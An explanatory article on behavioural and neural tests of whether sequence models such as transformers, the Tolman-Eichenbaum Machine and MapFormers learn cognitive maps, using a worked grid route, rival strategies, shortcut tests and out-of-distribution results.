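# Behavioural and neural tests for whether a sequence model has learned a cognitive map

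## What a cognitive map is and what can imitate one

A cognitive map is an internal model of how actions connect places or states, kept separate from what an agent finds at each place. The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948, in an article on rats running mazes. He proposed that rats build up "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", which determines what they do, whereas many psychologists of the time treated a rat's path through a maze as a string of learned responses to stimuli. Scholars disagree about how literally to take the phrase. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, reads the map as a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and dates the idea of a real map-like representation in the brain to the 1970s, when John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel revived the term. Research on neural networks uses the term in this later, literal sense.

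A sequence model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Suppose the series alternates between an agent's moves and what the agent finds after each one. A model that predicts the findings well may have learned the layout of the agent's world, or it may have learned regularities in the sequences that happen to give the right answers without representing the layout. To tell which, we need to define exactly what a cognitive map is and what can imitate one.

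### The map as a graph

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025), a paper on neural networks built to learn cognitive maps, defines such a map as a graph G = (N, E, R). N is a set of nodes, E is the set of edges between them, and R is a set of relations that gives each edge its type, such as the compass directions on a grid or the kinship relations in a family tree. Each node has a position and an observation. The positions and edges make up the structure, so the map stays the same if the observations are shuffled or all replaced.

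An action is an input that changes the position. Formally, it is a function a from positions to positions, with p(t+1) = a(p(t)). "Left" and "is the mother of" are both actions. An action has the same meaning at every position, which is why someone who knows how grids work doesn't have to relearn how to move around in a new city. An observation is an input that identifies what is at the current position without changing that position.

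Path integration means working out the current position by combining all the actions taken so far. In the notation of Rambaud and colleagues, the combined action from time j to time i is a(i−1) ∘ … ∘ a(j), where ∘ means "applied after". On a grid, combining actions is addition. If "right" is (+1, 0) and "up" is (0, +1), the sum of the moves is the displacement from the start. The order of the moves doesn't matter, and each move has an inverse that undoes it, as left undoes right. Order does matter in kinship. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, which introduced an influential network for learning both kinds of map, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out that "uncle" has to lead to the same place as father followed by brother, but not brother followed by father.

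An agent needs path integration because different places often give the same observation, a problem known as aliasing. In the 2022 review *How to build a cognitive map*, Whittington and McCaffary give the example of a pedestrian crossing a road, who should look right first in the United Kingdom and left first in Germany, though the roads may look alike. The pedestrian can't tell which country it is from a single glance, but can infer it from the sequence of earlier experiences. The agent therefore has to infer its position and keep track of it, which makes sequence models a natural place to look for maps.

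### The navigation task

The standard test bed turns navigation into next-token prediction, the training method behind most language models. A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. At every point in a sequence, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. For navigation, the sequence alternates actions and observations: a1, o1, a2, o2, ... After reading a1, o1, a2, the model has to predict o2.

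In the version that Rambaud and colleagues use, an agent moves for 128 steps over a square grid 64 squares wide. Each square is empty with probability one half and otherwise holds one of 16 objects. Empty squares have their own token. A random process, not the model, chooses the moves. It picks a direction and a run of one to three steps, because an agent that turned at random after every step would stay near its starting point. The input doesn't mark which tokens are actions and which are observations, so the model receives them all as arbitrary symbols.

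Each sequence comes from a new world with objects randomly assigned to squares. Only the structure of the grid carries over between worlds, so memorising where the bell stood in earlier ones doesn't help. The random assignment also makes most observations unpredictable, because even a perfect map can't predict what is on a square the agent has never visited. Rambaud and colleagues therefore train on all tokens but measure accuracy only when the agent returns to a square it has already visited. A model with a working map and a reliable memory should score 100% on this measure, called revisit accuracy.

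Such a model has to separate actions from observations, learn what each action does to the position, combine the actions in sequence, and store which observation belongs to which position (binding). *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (Ventura, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete solution, in about ten lines of pseudocode, for a related task in which the agent jumps between letters scattered over a plane. The program starts with the position (0, 0) and an empty dictionary. At each step it stores the current letter under the current position and adds the next displacement to the position. If the dictionary has a letter for the new position, the program outputs it, and otherwise it guesses.

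Neural networks have no dictionary and no position variable unless training or design produces something equivalent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, which could hold a running position. A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, uses attention to look up information from earlier in the sequence. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To make a prediction, it compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.

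The formula ignores token order, so a transformer needs a position encoding, a signal that usually marks each token's place in the sequence, such as fifth, or eight places back. Rotary encoding (RoPE), a common type, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows by a fixed amount with each token, so that their similarity depends on the distance between them. MapFormers instead use a rotation that depends on the tokens themselves and can learn to represent a place on a map. Because an ordinary transformer encodes place in the sequence, it can easily learn some imitations of a map.

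### A route worked by hand

Take a grid of three columns and three rows, numbered from the bottom left. The agent starts at column 0, row 0, and these are the contents of the squares it will visit:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | | empty | leaf |
| Row 1 | | frog | bell |
| Row 0 | start | cup | bell |

The agent makes nine moves, and the model reads each move followed by what is on the new square: right, cup; right, bell; left, cup; up, frog; up, empty; right, leaf; down, bell; left, frog; up, empty. Two of the squares hold a bell, so a bell alone is not enough to determine the agent's position.

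Three of the nine observations count towards revisit accuracy, and a model with a map gets all three right. The first comes at step 3, after the moves right, right and left. These add up to (1, 0), the square where the agent found the cup at step 1. By step 8 the agent has made three moves right, two left, two up and one down, which add up to (1, 1), where the frog was. Step 9 adds one more move up, giving (1, 2), which was empty at step 5.

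### Four rivals

A model can predict some revisits correctly without doing any of this arithmetic. The crudest way is to guess by frequency. About half the squares in the training worlds are empty, so a model that has learned only how common each token is will predict "empty" every time. On the worked route, it is wrong at steps 3 and 8 and right at step 9. Rambaud and colleagues trained a control network that is close to this model. It attends to the content of tokens and has no position encoding, so it has little information beyond which tokens have occurred. Its revisit accuracy on the two-dimensional grid was 16%.

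A transition cache is more capable. It stores separate triples of an observation, an action and the next observation. After step 2 the cache holds (cup, right, bell), and whenever the agent again goes right from a cup, the cache returns "bell". Ventura and colleagues contrast this format with one that binds labels to positions. In their task, where any of N letters can follow any other, a cache needs on the order of N² entries and a position-based memory only N. (The saving is smaller on a grid, where each square has four exits.) At step 3 of the worked route the cache has no entry for going left from a bell, so its prediction is only a guess. At step 8 it has one, but that entry comes from the bell in the bottom row, where a step left led to the cup. The cache returns "cup", and the correct answer is "frog". At step 9 the agent repeats its move from step 5, and the cache is right.

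Agents often step out and straight back, which returns them to the square they were on two steps earlier. A transformer with ordinary position encoding can exploit this by learning to copy the observation from two steps back, whatever the actions were. This correctly gives "cup" at step 3, but wrongly gives "leaf" at step 8 and "bell" at step 9. A model that copied from four steps back would get steps 8 and 9 right, because each completes a four-step loop, but would fail at step 3, where the sequence does not yet reach back that far.

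Rambaud and colleagues give good reason to take this rival seriously, using a simpler task called selective copying. A model has to repeat a string of symbols and leave out the blanks scattered among them. If the proportion of blanks never changes in training, the model can learn to look back a fixed distance. In their experiments, a transformer with rotary encoding copied perfectly with the 128 blanks it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 48% with 64 blanks and 22% with 256. Such tests are called out of distribution (OOD) because the test sequences differ in a controlled way from the training sequences.

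Finally, a model can use rules tied to particular routes, which connect a familiar string of actions with an answer. It might have learned that after "right, left" the observation from before those two moves comes back, and that the same holds after the loop "right, up, left, down". Such a model predicts the cup at step 3. But it has no rule for the closed loop "up, right, down, left" that ends at step 8, or for the loop that ends at step 9. With four possible actions there are 256 routes of four steps and more than a million of ten, so a model could store a complete set of rules for short routes but hardly for long ones.

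| Scored step | Map (correct) | Frequencies | Transition cache | Two steps back | Route rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cup | empty | no entry | cup | cup |
| 8 | frog | empty | cup | leaf | no rule |
| 9 | empty | empty | empty | bell | no rule |

### When a test is informative

A test can distinguish a map from its rivals only where they predict different things. Getting step 9 right is no evidence for a map over a transition cache, because both predict the same answer. Step 3 separates the map from the cache, but not from a rule about turning round. Only step 8 separates the map from all four rivals as set up here, and it would not do so if the fixed distance were four instead of two. A model could also combine rivals. If it copied from two steps back after a reversal and used a cache otherwise, it would score two out of three on this route without representing position. An average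 over many revisits can hide the same mixture, so a high score is weak evidence for a map unless the kinds of revisit it includes are known.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large pretrained model can match human data well overall and still fail on the contrasts that the experiment was designed to test. Even a good match does not by itself identify the mechanism that produced it.

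In Tolman's 1946 "sunburst" experiment, rats learned a roundabout path to food, then found it blocked and had to choose among new paths that fanned out in different directions. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that led almost straight to the food's old location. The result became a textbook demonstration of the cognitive map, although a lamp stood behind the food and the rats might have headed for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments with this maze, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. Only 6% showed animals heading for the light, so the lamp probably does not explain Tolman's result. Rats could choose a path in this maze in several ways, and Tolman's result does not show which they used.

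A test can also miss a map that a model has. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares two cases from animal research. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's unconscious cues, so observers credited him with an ability he lacked. Early studies of dogs made the opposite mistake. They concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because the dogs failed when the experimenter moved it inside a container. Later work showed that the dogs had been following the container. A sequence model might likewise path integrate correctly but fail a navigation test because it no longer retains an observation from 200 steps earlier. A low score is evidence against a map only if the model can handle the other parts of the task.

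Behavioural tests are also limited because even perfect predictions on every possible route would not show that a network has learned a map. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lookup table of move sequences that predicts every board state in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but which it would be unhelpful to credit with a model of the game. Li and colleagues prefer to look inside the network. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity, such as the agent's column on a grid, from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new sequences, the information is present in a form that is easy to read out. Li and colleagues also require that the same kind of probe fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network may have only passed the information along.

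Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a probe has found where a model represents position, and the model is about to make its prediction at step 9 of the worked route. The position should be column 1, row 2, and the prediction "empty". If the researchers shift the represented position one column to the right and change nothing else, a model that relies on a map should now predict "leaf". A model that relies on a transition cache should still predict "empty", because its answer depends only on the frog and the move up.

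## Testing steps the model has never taken

At step 8 of the worked route, the agent moved left from the upper bell to the frog. It had already visited both squares but had never moved from one to the other. A test of untried steps scores a model only on moves like this. Researchers let an agent explore a new world, pick out the steps it takes for the first time between two places it has already visited, and check whether the model predicts what the agent finds.

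A model with a map can do this, but a transition cache has no entry for the step and has to guess, unless aliasing supplies a misleading entry as it did at step 8. Whittington and colleagues drew the observation at each place at random from 45 possibilities, so a blind guess succeeds only about once in 45 tries. Random assignment also keeps neighbouring places from resembling each other, which would let a model predict the next observation without knowing the structure. (In a related test, Ventura and colleagues withheld certain eye movements from training, and their network scored 99.2% on them.)

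### How the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine predicts a new step

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine keeps positions and observations in separate groups of units. A vector g represents the position, a vector x the observation, and a vector p the combination of the two. A matrix M serves as the memory. Each step of the agent sets off four operations:

1. The network updates the position. It has a learned matrix W for each action a, and computes g(t) = f(g(t−1) + W(a)·g(t−1)), where f keeps every value between −1 and 1.
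2. It queries the memory with the new position. The query contains only the position part of a stored pattern, and up to five rounds of multiplication by M fill in the rest.
3. It reads the predicted observation from the completed pattern p.
4. When the real observation arrives, the network binds it to the position by multiplying every position unit used for memory with every observation unit. It stores the result in M by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, a rule known as Hebbian learning.

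Training adjusts the action matrices slowly over many worlds, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The memory starts empty in each new world and changes at every step. The matrices can therefore hold only the structure that all the worlds share, while the memory holds the details of the current one.

On the worked route, the matrix for "left" should turn the code for the upper bell's position into the code the network had at the frog on step 4. The memory then returns "frog". The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent has made this move before.

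Small errors in the position build up over a long walk. To correct them, the network can also query the memory with the current observation, retrieve the positions stored with similar observations, and adjust g. The correction uses only observations that have already arrived, so it cannot leak the answer to the step being tested.

For the spatial tests, Whittington and colleagues trained the network on square grids 8 to 11 places wide and on hexagonal ones. The agent wandered through each world for roughly 2,000 to 5,000 steps before moving to another with new observations. Early in training, the network needed many visits to a place before it could predict what was there. After 200 to 300 worlds, it could predict this on the second visit, even when the agent arrived from a new direction.

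The same test works for relations that aren't spatial. After reading a sequence such as A > B > C > D > E, the network correctly answered "B" when asked which item is three places above E. After learning that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it named Fran as Bob's niece. It had never seen E linked directly to B, or Bob to Fran, in those worlds, but it had learned in earlier ones how the relations combine.

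The result shows that training can find suitable action matrices when the architecture already separates positions from observations and receives actions through a separate input. An ordinary sequence model has neither feature. The design is also hard to scale. Rambaud and colleagues point out that the network must multiply its matrices one after another, so it cannot process a sequence in parallel, and that the designer must specify the possible actions in advance.

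### Places visited and connections travelled

A single correct prediction could be luck, so Whittington and colleagues compared the network with two ideal learners. A "node agent" knows the structure and needs to visit every place once, while an "edge agent" has to travel every connection. In their illustration, the node agent can infer all 42 links of a small world after 18 steps.

A grid of four columns and four rows has 16 places. Each row has three horizontal links and each column has three vertical ones, which makes 24 links. The agent can cross each link in two directions, so there are 48 directed steps. Suppose the agent goes along the bottom row, up one square, back along the next row, and so on to the top. It visits all 16 places in 15 steps. The table shows how many of the 48 steps different models could then predict.

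| Progress | Places visited | Map | Transition cache | Cache with a reversal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 8 of 16 | 24 (50%) | 7 (15%) | 14 (29%) |
| After 15 steps | 16 of 16 | 48 (100%) | 15 (31%) | 30 (63%) |

A map lets the model predict any step that ends on a visited square, whereas a cache covers only steps already taken and so cannot cover all 48 until the agent has made at least 48 moves. Both counts rise as the agent explores, so an improvement in accuracy alone does not favour either explanation. Accuracy is useful evidence when the two counts are far apart, as they are after step 15. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine's accuracy followed the share of places visited, not the share of connections travelled.

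The last column of the table shows how the test can mislead. Of the 33 steps still untried after the walk, 15 reverse a step the agent has taken. A cache with an added rule that left undoes right could predict these 15, and averaging over all untried steps would make it seem to have most of a map. The other 18 steps cross links the agent has never used in either direction. A test is more convincing if it scores these 18 separately.

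### The novel shortcut in animals

Route planning is a harder form of the test because the agent has to choose a whole series of moves, some of them untried, that ends at a particular place. Animal researchers have long tested this with novel shortcuts, which are direct paths the animal has never taken between familiar places. Tolman treated such shortcuts as a sign of a cognitive map. In 1978 O'Keefe and Nadel used them as the behavioural criterion for distinguishing a map from a "route", a chain of landmarks that the animal approaches one after another.

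In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, Bennett (1996) argued that no experiment had demonstrated a map in this sense in any animal, humans included. He listed three simpler explanations that an experiment would have to rule out. The animal may have taken the path before, without the experimenter knowing. It may have used path integration, which needs no memory of landmarks. Or it may have recognised a familiar landmark near the goal from a new angle and headed for it.

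Honeybees were the most disputed case. James Gould reported in 1986 that bees took a novel shortcut between two feeding sites. Several groups repeated the experiment and either failed to find the effect or found it only when the bees could see prominent landmarks across the gap between the sites. Bennett argued that landmarks could also explain the results of a 1973 study in which Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food. The chimpanzees later collected the food by shorter paths than the one Menzel had taken, but they could have been moving from one recognised landmark to the next. Bennett concluded that researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map".

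Later studies answer parts of this objection. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) describes work by Harten and colleagues, who tracked fruit bats from their first flight and saw them take novel shortcuts both inside their home ranges and from outside. A complete flight record shows whether a path is new, but does not by itself rule out steering by a distant landmark. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) reports that people's most frequent routes and detours to a target were ones they had not travelled while exploring. People also usually chose the path that was shortest in distance over others with the same connections. Chrastil and Warren infer that people learn a graph of places with local distances, which contains more information than a set of memorised routes but less than a full survey map.

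Tests can also hide landmarks by removing sensory feedback. In *Generalizable Relational Inference with Cognitive Maps*, people and monkeys mentally navigated a learned sequence of landmarks without this feedback, and both generalised to pairs of start and target landmarks they had not trained on. A neural network generalised to new pairs better with a memory modelled on the hippocampus than without it.

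Bennett's three explanations apply differently to sequence models. He treated path integration as an alternative to a map because he defined a map as a memory of landmarks. In sequence models, path integration is one component of the map, and the model cannot use it to predict "frog" unless it has also stored where the frog is. Researchers can establish that a step is new more easily than with wild animals because they have a record of every move, but they have to check the training data as well as the test sequence. Distant landmarks are usually absent because the model receives one observation at a time. The closest equivalent to such landmarks is a world in which neighbouring places have similar observations.

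### Planning with clone-structured graphs

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that learns a map as an explicit graph. The model gives every observation several hidden states, or clones, and each clone can come to represent one of the places where that observation occurs. On the worked route, "bell" would need two clones, one where going left leads to the cup and one where it leads to the frog.

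The model learns which clone belongs where by expectation maximisation. The algorithm alternates between using the whole sequence to estimate which clone was active at each step and using those estimates to revise the probability that each action leads from one clone to another. To plan a route, the model fixes the current clone and the goal, spreads probability outwards from the current clone until some reaches the goal, and works backwards to recover the actions.

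In one experiment, the agent took 50,000 random steps through a room with 48 places and only four different observations. The model recovered the layout using exactly 48 hidden states. Such a room has 164 directed steps, so the agent took each about 300 times on average. The learned graph is in effect a transition cache that stores places instead of observations. It resolves aliasing by distinguishing places that share an observation, but the experiment does not test untried steps.

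Two other experiments do test new routes. In the first, George and colleagues trained a model on separate walks through two rooms that overlapped in one corner, with 10,000 steps in each. One room also contained a decoy patch that looked identical to the overlap. The model joined the rooms at the correct patch and could then plan routes from one to the other, although the agent had never made such a journey.

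In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model in one room and moved it to a second with the same layout but different observations. They kept the learned transitions and let the model relearn only which observation belonged to each state. After 20 steps along the edge of the new room, the model planned a shortest route back to the start through squares the agent had not visited in that room. When the researchers blocked a route, the model found another that was also optimal. During random exploration, the model learned the whole room by the time the agent had visited every place, just as a node agent would.

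However, the two rooms had identical layouts, so the model could reuse a stored floor plan. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine had to handle grids of several sizes, which is stronger evidence of general knowledge about grids. But George and colleagues note that, unlike their own model, it cannot plan towards a goal chosen at test time.

*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) removes some practical limits of clone-structured graphs. It trains them by gradient descent, the method used for other neural networks, and their inputs are images that never repeat exactly instead of a fixed set of symbols. The learned graphs contained every true connection in all four test environments.

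### A transformer that predicted well and planned badly

Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, found a large gap between prediction and planning. They trained a four-layer transformer on random walks through a room of 15 by 20 squares, where each square gave one of four observations. A patch of 4 by 4 squares appeared twice, so even a fairly long stretch of observations could be ambiguous about location. Averaged over ten such rooms, the transformer predicted the next observation with 99.0% accuracy.

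Each room had only 1,200 combinations of square and action, and its training walks contained 819,200 observations, so the transformer had seen each combination nearly 700 times on average. Its accuracy is good evidence that it could tell similar-looking places apart, but weak evidence that it could predict the result of a step it had never taken.

For the planning test, Dedieu and colleagues took new 400-step walks and asked for a route from the agent's position at step 50 to its position at step 350. The walk itself provided a 300-step route, while the shortest route averaged about 11 steps. The transformer found a valid route shorter than the walk's in only 29.5% of cases, and those routes were on average about 17 times as long as the shortest one.

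They then added a bottleneck to the transformer that compressed its internal activity after each observation into one of 1,000 discrete codes. They built a graph by counting which code followed which after each action, and passed it to a standard shortest-path program. In 99.55% of cases, this system found a shorter route than the original walk, and that route was always the shortest possible. Its prediction accuracy was 99.06%, almost the same as the plain transformer's.

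The comparison was uneven because the plain transformer had no shortest-path program. Dedieu and colleagues gave it 100 random sequences of 300 actions and had it predict the observations along each. Whenever a predicted observation matched the one at the goal, they checked whether the transformer could predict the next 50 observations of the original walk from there. Random actions are a poor way to find a short route, even with a perfect map. If the goal is five squares away in one direction and six in the other, only 462 of the roughly 4.2 million sequences of 11 actions lead straight to it, or about one in 9,000. The low score therefore partly reflects the search method and does not show that the transformer lacked a map.

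Comparing two versions of the bottleneck model is more informative, because both used the same shortest-path program. The successful version learned to predict the next three observations. A version trained to predict only one was 98.9% accurate but improved on the original walk in only 6.6% of cases. It had given the same code to different places with identical neighbours, so its graph contained shortcuts that did not exist in the room. A model can therefore predict the next step almost perfectly and still have a seriously wrong map.

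### Transformers that find shortcuts

Later experiments show that plain transformers can plan when trained to do so. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best next move towards a reward, given a record of earlier exploration. They tested it on grids of 5 by 5 squares with observations it had never encountered. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of simulations, often through squares that were not in the record. Choosing moves at random produced a shortcut in 2%.

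Neighbouring squares had similar observations in these grids, which might have helped the transformer as distant landmarks help an animal, but Fang and Rajan found no meaningful difference with uncorrelated observations. The grid's layout never changed, so the transformer may have learned that one layout in training. Their analysis of its internal activity suggests that it chose moves using partial results it had stored while reading the record. It did not seem to simulate routes through a model of the grid, or to use the standard alternative of gradually learning the value of each move.

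In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of training. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sequences from 4-by-4 grids, with the squares randomly renamed in each sequence. One copy, trained to continue random walks, was tested on a tour through all 16 squares. It had to complete the step back to the start, a step it had not yet taken between two squares it had visited, and it was right every time. The answer is always the first square of the tour, though, so a test with a mixture of untried steps would be more demanding.

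Another copy learned to produce shortest paths after reading a walk that visited each square once. It reached 100%, so a plain transformer can plan optimal routes in a small world. But it scored only 3.6% on paths from edge to edge of a 5 by 5 grid, and Baumgartner and colleagues found a clear map-like code only in the copy trained on random walks. Successful planning is therefore not enough to show that a model has a map either, at least when the test routes resemble those in training.

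*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports successful long-range planning in mazes using two learned models together. One learned how places relate over shorter and longer stretches of time from pairs of observations without action labels. The other predicted the immediate result of each possible action. The planner used the second model to generate options and the first to judge which brought it closer to the goal, so its success is evidence about the combination and not about either model alone.

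## Testing longer routes and larger worlds

The GPT-2 copy that planned perfectly on 4-by-4 grids failed almost every time on a 5-by-5 grid. Researchers can test for this kind of failure by training a model on routes of one length in worlds of one size, then changing the length and the size but keeping the meaning of every action. Path integration adds up 500 moves by the same rule as five, so a model that relies on it should score about the same, while a habit fitted to the training sequences may stop working.

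Rambaud and colleagues tested MapFormers this way on a line, where the agent can only move left or right, and on a square grid. They changed three settings at once. The last row of the table follows from the share of empty squares and the 16 equally common objects.

| Setting | Training | Dense test | Sparse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a walk | 128 | 64 | 256 or 512 |
| Width of the world | 64 | 32 | 128 |
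| Share of empty squares | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that two squares look alike | 27% | 8% | 64% |

The paper gives two lengths for the sparse test, 256 steps in the results table and 512 in the appendix, so the test walks were either two or four times as long as the training walks.

A longer walk includes returns to places the agent left more steps ago than in any training walk. A model that copies from a fixed number of steps back, or that has stored a list of short loops, cannot handle these returns. A wider world lets the agent get further from its start. On a line of 64 squares, the agent can never be more than 63 squares away, so a model that learned a separate code for each distance has no code for 64 or more. Width matters less on the square grid, because an agent that moves in runs of one to three steps typically ends a 128-step walk only about 17 squares from its start, and a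 512-step walk about 35 squares away.

Empty squares affect a transition cache most. A cache distinguishes places by what the agent finds there, so it works better when few squares look alike and worse when most do. A model with a map should score equally well on all three settings, whereas a model with a cache should do better on the dense test and worse on the sparse one. A good score on the dense test alone is therefore little evidence of a map.

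### How a MapFormer keeps track of position

A MapFormer is a transformer with a different position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of units, called blocks, and rotates each block by an angle that depends on the tokens read so far. A head (one set of queries, keys and values) with 64 units has 32 blocks. The network works out the angles in four steps:

1. A learned matrix reduces each token's vector to a few numbers, which represent a movement. On a square grid two numbers are enough, one for each direction.
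2. A second learned matrix expands these into one number Δ for each block.
3. The network adds up the Δ of every token from the start of the sequence to the current one.
4. It multiplies the sum by the block's speed ω, which is also learned, and rotates the block by the result.

For token t, the angle is θ(t) = ω·(Δ(1) + … + Δ(t)), and the rotation matrix is

R(θ) = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ].

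When attention compares the query at token i with the key at token j, the result depends on the difference between their rotations, θ(i) − θ(j), which is ω times the agent's net movement between the two tokens. If the agent has returned to the same square, the net movement is zero and the query lines up with the key.

Ordinary rotary encoding (RoPE) is the special case where Δ is 1 for every token and the speeds are fixed, so the angle is ω·t.

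On the worked route, the agent finds the frog at step 4 and returns to the same square at step 8. The moves in between are up, right, down and left, which sum to zero, so a MapFormer can find the frog by its position. RoPE's angle depends on how many tokens back the frog is, which is seven. The angle would be the same if the agent had moved right four times, even though it would then be four squares from the frog.

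A single block can't encode position well. If it turns by 10° per square, neighbouring squares are hard to tell apart, because the cosine of 10° is 0.985 and a perfect match gives 1. Turning by 90° per square separates neighbours clearly, but the angle repeats every four squares. The network therefore needs several blocks that turn at different speeds, and it needs more of them in larger worlds.

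The input doesn't mark which tokens are moves, so training has to find a suitable movement for each of the four directions and a movement close to zero for every observation. Because the network only has to add movements, it can process a whole sequence in parallel, unlike the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine.

Rambaud and colleagues built two variants. MapWM, named after working memory, rotates the transformer's ordinary queries and keys, so the same units carry both content and position. MapEM, named after episodic memory, keeps position separate from content. It rotates one learned query vector and one learned key vector by the summed movements, computes a second set of attention weights from them, and multiplies these by the content-based weights. This doubles the computation needed for attention. One version, MapEM-s, uses only the position weights.

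### Scores on a line and on a grid

All the MapFormers in these tests had one layer and one head of 64 units, while the baselines had up to four layers. One baseline, TAPE, uses a position encoding that each layer revises with its own attention weights. Unlike a MapFormer, it has no built-in way to add up moves. The revisit accuracies below come from an earlier version of the paper. "Familiar" means new worlds with the training settings.

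| Model | Line: familiar | Line: dense | Line: sparse | Grid: familiar | Grid: dense | Grid: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, 1 layer | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| RoPE, 4 layers | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| TAPE, 1 layer | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TAPE, 4 layers | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| MapWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
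| MapEM, content and position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MapEM-s, position only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The MapFormers' scores hardly change between settings, as expected from path integration. Their small losses on the sparse grid are probably because a longer walk can reach more places, and the number grows with the square of the distance. Position alone works slightly better than position and content together, because the latest token is a move, and its content doesn't help predict what the agent will find.

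On the line, RoPE followed the pattern expected of a cache, scoring best on the dense test and worst on the sparse one. Four-layer TAPE got more than half of the returns right in familiar conditions but lost accuracy on both tests. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the training settings. Its accuracy also dropped in the selective copying task, from 100% with the familiar 128 blanks to 88% with 64 and 10% with 256. Both MapFormer variants stayed at 100%.

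### Whether empty squares count

If revisit accuracy includes returns to empty squares, a model that always answered "empty" would score 0.50 in familiar conditions, 0.20 on the dense test and 0.80 on the sparse test. Every baseline in the table scores far below 0.80 on the sparse test, and RoPE scores below 0.50 even in familiar conditions. A trained network should at least match a constant answer it could learn from token frequencies alone.

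The numbers make sense if the score leaves out empty squares. Always answering "empty" would then score zero, and picking one of the 16 objects at random would score about 0.06.

This way of scoring would also penalise uncertain predictions. Suppose a model gives "frog" a probability of 40% and "empty" 60%. Its most likely answer, "empty", counts as wrong if the frog is there, even though the model had partly identified the place. Some of the gap between the baselines and the MapFormers could come from answers like this. The probability a model gives to the correct object would be a fairer measure of what it has learned.

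### Why a deeper transformer did well on familiar routes

The one-layer RoPE model could not have solved the task, however long it trained. Its queries and keys come directly from single tokens, so the attention score between the latest move and an earlier observation depends only on those two tokens and the distance between them, not on the moves in between. With more layers, an early layer can combine the moves and a later one can use the result.

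In the table, though, four layers do no better than one. A four-layer network can represent anything a one-layer network can, so the low score suggests that its training had not succeeded. For the latest version of the paper, Rambaud and colleagues trained the deepest baselines until they converged. Four-layer RoPE then scored 0.95 on the line in familiar conditions, close to a MapFormer's score, and 0.70 on the sparse test.

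Earlier theoretical work offers a likely reason for the drop. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied systems with a fixed set of states, such as an agent's positions on a line, and inputs that move the system from one state to another. A recurrent network can follow such a system step by step, but a transformer has far fewer layers than the sequence has steps, so it needs another method. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can always combine inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For a line with a wall at each end, they showed that two layers can be enough.

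They then trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 inputs and giving the network the correct state at every step. For every system, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

Many of these solutions failed when the sequences changed. In one task, which was to track whether a switch was on or off after a random series of toggles, the transformers seemed to count the toggles and then check whether the count was odd or even. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on test sequences whose number of toggles had been rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences, where a recurrent network still made no errors. Shifting the position encodings at random during training helped but did not solve the problem, so unfamiliar position signals were only part of the cause.

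The four-layer RoPE transformer may have learned something similar on the line. It could path-integrate by subtracting the number of left moves from the number of right moves, then look for an earlier token with the same total. But a later layer would have had to learn from examples how to match each total, and the sparse test produces totals that never occurred in training. If the transformer did work this way, its map covered only the range of totals seen in training.

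A MapFormer also adds up moves, but the size of the total doesn't matter. Rotation works for any angle, and attention depends only on the difference between two totals, so two totals of 90 match as well as two totals of 5. Liu and colleagues noted that periodic functions such as the sine would remove the need to memorise counts, and a rotation is made up of sines and cosines.

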